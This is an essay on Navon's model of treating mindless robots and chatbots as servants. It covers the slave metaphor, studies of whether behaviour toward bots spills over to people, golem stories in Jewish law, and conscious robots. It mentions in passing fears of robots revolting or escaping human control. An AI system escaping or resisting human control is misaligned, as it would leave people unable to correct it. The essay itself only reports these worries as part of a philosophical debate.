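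### "Servant", and treating a robot as an end

Navon argues that people need the repugnant word "slave", yet he recommends "servant" because it is less polarising. He says a slave is a mere means, while an owner can treat a servant as an end. He also borrows the philosopher Steve Petersen's distinction between a slave, who works against his will, and a servant, who wants to work. Coeckelbergh doubts that the two words differ much. If they do, Navon loses the disgust his argument depends on. Plenty of respectable people have had servants. Bryson cites a survey of British villages between 1574 and 1821 in which about 30% of households did. An owner who thinks of his robot as a servant has little reason to recoil, and so little reason to remember that it isn't conscious.

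"Treating it as an end" is also an odd instruction. In Kant's ethics, a person is an end because he is a rational being with purposes of his own, and a mindless robot has none. Navon's thesis suggests a better formula, "informed virtuosity", meaning behaving well for the sake of one's own character while remembering what the robot is. On this reading, the owner treats a thing with the manners he would owe a person. That is consistent, but it brings Navon close to the make-believe he rejected in Rodogno, since the owner knowingly behaves as if the robot had a mind.

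### Companions, colonialism and revolt

Coeckelbergh objects that the slave metaphor limits the roles robots can have. Navon answers that carers, cleaners, teachers and hotel concierges can all be servants. The only role he excludes is the companion, which he would ban because he fears that robots would displace human friends. He does not weigh the good a companion robot might do for a lonely person. Bryson also opposes robot companions, but she notes that isolated elderly people are healthier with companion animals such as dogs, and she allows that strong attachment to a robot may sometimes do good.

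Coeckelbergh also draws on Hegel, who held that masters lose touch with reality by depending on their slaves. Coeckelbergh expects automation to leave people dependent on machines and alienated from nature. Navon accepts that this may happen but says it would happen whatever people called the machines, and he regards it as the trade-off for freedom from drudgery.

In his 2018 book *Robot Rights*, Gunkel suggested that "slave" may be the wrong metaphor. Jewish, Roman and American law held slaves criminally responsible, for example, but punishment means nothing to a robot. Navon replies that a metaphor carries over only some features, and that robots are like slaves in that they serve people, bear no responsibility for their actions, and have no direct moral claim on anyone. He notes that engineers have called one component a "master" and another a "slave" without implying anything more. But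 Bryson noted in a 2021 update to her post that engineers were reconsidering those terms.

Gunkel returned to the subject in a chapter of his 2023 book, *Person, Thing, Robot*, where he argued against proposals to give robots the status of Roman slaves, who were partly things and partly persons. Smith's (2023) review of the book quotes his warning that reviving slavery for AI serves one particular culture. Gunkel writes that extending it to other cultures "risks reproducing the injustices and injuries of colonialism".

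Navon's earlier reply about metaphors doesn't answer this, because Gunkel is concerned with the institution's history and whose norms it would spread. Navon could say that he draws on Jewish rather than Roman law. But his remedy also depends on a particular culture, since it works only on people who find slavery abhorrent. He anticipates the objection that many or most owners would not find it so, and relies instead on the rules of courtesy and the robot's complaints.

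Gregory Jerome Hampton, who compares robots with slaves in literature and film, argues that people want both for the same reason, cheap labour. He fears that robot slaves will encourage racism. Navon replies that robots have no will of their own, and he sees no reason to expect racism unless owners mistreat the robots or the robots imitate a particular race.

Kevin LaGrandeur, drawing on Aristotle, warns that powerful slaves revolt. Navon answers that a mindless machine has no will to revolt. LaGrandeur also worries that people may give machines so much control that they no longer understand them. This could happen even if the machines have no will, and Navon treats it as another drawback of automation.

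### Does behaviour toward machines carry over to people?

Onlookers often treat the abuse of a robot as evidence about the abuser. In *Whether We Care, How We Reason* (2026), Yang, Ma and colleagues showed 201 people videos of someone mistreating a spider-like, two-footed or humanoid robot. Whether people extended moral concern to the robot depended on how humanlike it was. In *Beyond the Uncanny Valley* (2025), participants talked about property and sentience when the robot was less lifelike, and more about the abuser's character when it was more humanlike. Some thought the cruelty could extend to living beings. These studies show how people judge the abuse of robots, but not whether abusing a robot changes the abuser.

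How an owner treats a robot could change how he treats people, for better or worse. *Ascribing consciousness to artificial intelligence* describes two possible effects of ranting at a chatbot. It may make someone less likely to lash out at people afterwards ("relief") or more likely to ("practice"). The paper concludes that most of the evidence so far favours practice, but *Can chatbots teach us how to behave?* calls the effect on real-life interactions unclear.

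The experiment closest to Navon's shouting owner used ChatGPT rather than a robot. Bernays, Henriques Pereira and Menges (2026), in *How Human is AI?*, recruited American supervisors and randomly told them to praise ChatGPT, blame it, express anger at it or stay neutral while working on two tasks. The supervisors then replied by email, without AI, to an imaginary subordinate who had forgotten a required product test. In 151 replies, those who had blamed ChatGPT expressed more negative emotion than those who had praised it (average ratings of 2.21 and 1.38) and more hostility (2.08 and 1.21).

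This partly supports Navon's concern about manners. Bernays and colleagues report no significant difference between the blaming and neutral groups, so praise may have made people kinder rather than blame making them harsher. That would still support Navon's view that owners should say "thank you", and it would count against Sparrow's view that kindness to robots does nothing for virtue. But the effect followed one short session in which people behaved as instructed, and the researchers did not test whether it lasted.

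Other experiments suggest that dealing with machines can affect people even when nobody abuses the machine. *People judge others more harshly after talking to bots* (Tey, Mazar and colleagues, 2024) reports two studies with 1,261 people in total. Those who had worked with an AI later rated another person's work more negatively than those who thought they had worked with a human.

Harrell and Traeger (2025), in *Evidence of spillovers from (non)cooperative human-bot to human-human interactions*, tested cooperation in two experiments with 4,171 people. Participants played ten rounds of a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player can gain by betraying the other but both do better if they cooperate. The researchers told some participants that their partner was a bot and others that it was a human, but every partner was a program. Participants then played with a real person. Those who thought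 their first partner was a bot cooperated less with the new one. Their odds of cooperating were 0.48 times those of the other group in the first experiment and 0.74 times in the second.

In the first experiment, those participants were also more likely to doubt that the second partner was real, which may explain part of the difference. The second experiment removed that difference in suspicion, and the effect was smaller but remained. Participants also cooperated more afterwards if their first partner had always cooperated or had copied the participant's last move than if it had played at random, whether that partner was a bot or a supposed human.

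None of these experiments tested whether calling a robot a "slave" or "servant" makes people less attached to it, and Navon offers no test of his own. But Harrell and Traeger tested the effect of a label, because the partners described as human ran the same programs as those described as bots. In the second experiment, people reported less empathy for a partner as soon as they learned it was a bot, before it had made a move. This partly explained why they later cooperated less with a human. Navon wants owners to remember that their robot is only a machine, and these results suggest that the reminder may make them colder toward people. Participants were not told to be courteous, so the experiments do not show whether Navon's "please" and "thank you" would offset the effect.

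## Robots with minds: Navon's later work and other Jewish views

Navon's servant owner model applies only to robots that aren't conscious. An owner keeps his distance from a mindless robot by thinking of it as his slave. If the robot were conscious, he would be an actual slaveholder, which Navon thinks is forbidden today. The reasons based on the servant's own worth, which Navon had set aside for machines, would also apply again.

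Navon uses "consciousness" to mean more than feeling. A dog that thinks about a bone has what he calls first-order consciousness. A person eating a steak can also ask why he is eating it and what that means for the cow. Navon calls this second-order consciousness and identifies it with the human soul. He thinks a machine that had it would have the moral status of a human being. A robot that could feel but not reflect on itself would fit neither of his categories, mindless machine or person. The Jewish laws on animals might be the best guide to treating it, since they let people own animals and put them to work but not abuse them.

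### Chatbots as servants

In 2021, Navon applied the model to mindless social robots. But ChatGPT became popular first, and in the thesis he extends the model to any mindless AI that engages people as if it were human. His examples include Siri, Alexa and a virtual girlfriend called Caryn.AI.

The rules about speech apply easily to chatbots, since a user can thank a chatbot and avoid shouting at it. Ownership is harder to apply because ChatGPT is a service that a company runs for many people at once. A user therefore has less reason to think of it as his slave, and Navon relies on that thought to keep him detached. Caryn.AI is an odd example because Navon's model rules out robot companions, so he would presumably advise its users to stop using it.

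### Petersen's laundry robot

Most writers Navon surveys think it would be wrong to build conscious robots as servants, but Steve Petersen argues that designers may build a robot that wants to serve, as long as it has a good life. He says a good life requires pleasure, fulfilled desires, higher goods and freedom. His example is a laundry robot designed to enjoy folding clothes and take pride in helping others. It could also have intellectual interests, such as the chemistry of materials and the geometry of folds. Nobody could own it, and it would be free to leave, but it would want to stay. Its desire to serve could be as strong as the strongest human cravings.

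Petersen also compares making the robot with having children, whose lives will probably fall short of ideal. He argues that if people may add "worthwhile but nonideal lives" to the world, they may also make the laundry robot, even if its life is relatively unfulfilling.

Navon answers that parents accept limits they cannot control, while the robot's designers would impose one deliberately. He cites "wrongful life" lawsuits, in which an impaired child seeks damages from people whose negligence led to its birth, and the Talmud's rule that a man should not marry into a family afflicted with epilepsy or leprosy. These comparisons prove less than he wants. The legal philosopher Joel Feinberg, whom he quotes, is writing about a child born "into a life not worth living", whereas Petersen's robot has a life worth living. Navon concedes that comparing a lack of autonomy to a genetic impairment may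 sound exaggerated, but he justifies it with an account of what life is for.

### The highest good

In "Eudemonia of a Machine" (2025), also a chapter of his thesis, Navon takes this account from Aristotle and Maimonides. The prophet Jeremiah tells people to glory in knowing God, who exercises mercy, justice and righteousness, rather than in wisdom, might or riches. In the *Guide of the Perplexed*, Maimonides reads this as a description of human perfection, in which a person comes to know God, as far as anyone can, and then resolves to imitate God's kindness, justice and righteousness.

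Scholars disagree about how Maimonides relates knowledge to good conduct. Many think that knowledge is the goal and that good conduct flows from it. Albert Friedberg suggests that Maimonides gave up on intellectual perfection as unattainable, which would leave moral perfection as the goal. Navon follows Isadore Twersky, who held that knowledge and conduct strengthen each other and together form the goal, and thinks Maimonides' last law on slaves supports this reading.

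People need freedom to pursue this goal. Maimonides asks what room there would be for the Torah if some force in a person's nature drew him irresistibly to one course. Navon argues that a programmed desire to serve would be such a force and would condemn the robot to a life without meaning. He quotes Moshe Cordovero, a sixteenth-century Jewish mystic, who imagined the soul of an artificial servant crying out that it had no chance to "complete itself". He also cites Kant's view that people owe it to themselves to be "no man's lackey". On this view, designers would wrong a being by making it unable to treat itself as an end, even if it was content.

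The argument is persuasive for a robot that cannot want anything except to serve. In *Against Willing Servitude*, Bales discusses such AI systems, "mere servants" that are roughly as cognitively sophisticated as humans but have no desires unrelated to their servitude. Petersen's robot, however, is free to leave. Navon removes that freedom in a footnote, where he defines an artificial servant as a being "without the capacity to break free of this fate". People with strong cravings also still pursue wisdom and kindness, and a robot that loved folding laundry could likewise study and be merciful. Navon himself notes that Maimonides thought people were born with predispositions that they had to learn to control.

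Navon has a better reply, which he takes from the philosopher Maciej Musial. People may expect a tall man to play basketball, but he can reject the expectation fairly easily. A robot designed to play basketball would carry that expectation for life, and it would be unequal to everyone who had not been designed. This inequality would remain even if the designers made its desire to play weak enough to resist. Musial concludes that designers may give robots only random desires, much as humans get theirs. But then they could not count on the robot to do laundry, so they would have little reason to build it as a servant.

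### The man Rava made

People might still want conscious robots as children, friends or partners. The philosopher Julian Savulescu argues that parents should have children who will enjoy the best possible life, and Navon points out that this principle could favour artificial children over human ones. Others fear that conscious robots would suffer discrimination, compete with people for resources or escape human control. Navon thinks these consequences are too speculative to settle the question. In "Let Us Make Man in Our Image" (2023), he turns instead to a story in the Talmud (Sanhedrin 65b).

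The sage Rava says that the righteous could create a world if they wished. He creates a man and sends him to Rabbi Zeira, who speaks to the man and gets no answer. Zeira concludes that his colleagues made the man and tells him to return to his dust.

Navon reads this as a failed experiment in which Rava tried to make a being with a human soul but produced an animal in human form. Zeira destroyed it. Navon says the Talmud never returns to Rava's side, and he infers that Zeira's position is also the Talmud's. Since rabbinic tradition treats a great teacher's conduct as a source of law, Navon concludes that Jewish law forbids making a sentient being in human form, whether its mind is like an animal's or a person's. He thinks non-Jews should observe the ban too. Because no test can establish whether a machine is conscious, he also wants to ban attempts to make a conscious one.

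Zeira's conduct is a weak basis for a law. Rava, who made the man, was also a great teacher, so if the conduct of sages creates law, Navon needs some other reason to follow Zeira over Rava. Zeira also destroyed the man without saying that nobody should make another. In 2023 Navon supposed that Zeira would have protested even if the man had answered him. In *AI Personhood from the Perspective of Jewish Philosophy*, Navon (2025) says that Zeira was testing whether the man was a person, since killing a person would be murder. On that reading, Zeira destroyed the man because he wasn't a person, and this is little evidence about whether Rava was wrong to make him.

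The story continues with two sages who created a calf every Sabbath eve and ate it, and the Talmud later permits this. Some readers, including the rabbis J. David Bleich and Asher Weiss, think the permission extends to making a man. Navon thinks it doesn't, because it comes four pages after the story and mentions only the calf. He admits in a note that the delay has a technical explanation, since the Talmud doesn't discuss which kinds of creation are allowed until that point.

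A mystical tale, perhaps from the ninth century, condemns making such a man more directly. The prophet Jeremiah and his son Ben Sira create a man with "The Lord God is True" written on his forehead. The man erases a letter, which changes "true" to "dead", and warns them that people will abandon God and follow them instead. He then tells them how to unmake him. Navon considers this man the only golem in Jewish literature with a human-level mind. Navon doesn't base his ban on the tale, because mystical texts carry less legal weight than the Talmud and because the tale is about loss of faith.

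### Can a golem join a prayer quorum?

Zvi Ashkenazi (1660–1718) had already used Zeira's conduct to answer a legal question. By family tradition, his ancestor Elijah of Chelm had created a man, and Ashkenazi asked whether such a man could count toward the ten people needed for communal prayer. *Halakhic Responses to Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Machines* (Nevins, 2019) quotes his answer. Ashkenazi first considered that the Talmud treats someone who raises an orphan as the child's parent, so a man made by the righteous might count as their offspring. He decided against including such a man because Zeira would not have destroyed the creature if it had been of use in prayer. He added that destroying it was not murder, since he read Genesis 9:6 as protecting only someone formed inside another human being.

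Ashkenazi's ruling supports Navon's method but not his conclusion. Ashkenazi treats Zeira's conduct as evidence of the law and uses it to decide the golem's status. He does not derive from it a ban on making golems, and he mentions his ancestor's golem without criticism.

Ashkenazi's reading of Genesis is a more serious problem for Navon, because a conscious robot would have no mother. On that reading, destroying the robot would not be murder, whatever it experienced. Navon calls the view anomalous, although he names three later rabbis who repeated it. He also cites Bleich's conjecture that rabbis who took this position were thinking only of beings without reason. Ashkenazi's son, Jacob Emden, did emphasize reason. He thought the golem lacked understanding and compared it to a dog trained to run errands. Emden also reported that Elijah, fearing his golem would destroy the world, tore the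 divine name from its forehead and was badly scratched.

Nevins applies these sources to AI in a responsum, a written answer to a question of Jewish law. The Conservative movement's law committee approved it by 18 votes to none. He concludes that people can manufacture intelligence but not a soul. A robot may bring a prayer book to someone who cannot move, but it can't perform a commandment for him. Nevins uses the golem to set limits on what an artificial being can do, whereas Navon uses it to forbid making one. In a note, Nevins suggests that the ultimate challenge with AI may be restraining it rather than creating it.

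Nevins does share one idea with the servant owner model, that a person's experience of a machine can matter even if the machine experiences nothing. Jews generally may not ask a non-Jew to do forbidden work for them on the Sabbath. Nevins applies the same restriction to autonomous machines, partly because asking a machine feels much like asking a person.

### When nobody can tell

Both the servant owner model and the ban on conscious servants are easiest to apply when people know whether a robot is conscious. Some religious thinkers would have little doubt about this. In Jewish Life's *Souls, Silicon and Sanity*, Navon recalls that he first thought the answer was obvious, because there are animal souls and human souls, "but there's not a machine soul". Cordovero denied that people could bring a soul into an artificial body, and Nevins calls artificial life without a soul "always virtual,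 never quite real". Navon suggests in his 2023 article that the story of Rava teaches that humans cannot make a being with a human-level mind. But the medieval Spanish scholar Meir Abulafia thought God might grant a golem a soul if its maker was perfectly righteous.

Bales notes that experts remain substantially divided over AI consciousness, and cites several sceptics, including the philosophers John Searle and Peter Godfrey-Smith. He concludes that people should stay open to the possibility that future AI systems could be conscious.

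By 2025 Navon was resolving such cases with the Jewish legal rule that a person in doubt about a biblical commandment must take the stricter course. He argues that once people have reasonable doubt about whether a machine has human-level consciousness, they must treat it as a full person, since otherwise they risk cruelty, enslavement and murder. In a note, he suggests that Jewish law would prohibit slavery even in a case of doubt. An owner with such doubt about a robot would therefore have to give up owning it.

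But Navon doesn't say what makes a doubt reasonable. If disagreement among experts is enough, some of today's chatbots might already qualify, yet he describes today's machines as mindless. If a reasonable doubt requires positive evidence, he has to say what would count, since he thinks no existing test is conclusive.

The stricter course is not always clear either. Navon warns that people who wrongly treat machines as persons may sacrifice humans for them. If a fire threatened both a human and a robot that might be conscious, being strict about the robot's life could mean being lax about the human's. Full personhood, as he defines it, also includes moral accountability, and punishing a machine that might have no mind would hardly be cautious.

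Some of the model's advice would still be useful to an owner in doubt. He could speak calmly, avoid humiliating the robot and listen to its complaints, which would take little effort and would matter a great deal if the robot turned out to be conscious. But he should stop reminding himself that it is only a machine, because he no longer knows that. He would also have trouble interpreting its complaints. Navon wants manufacturers to program robots to object to mistreatment, so a robot would object whether or not it felt anything.
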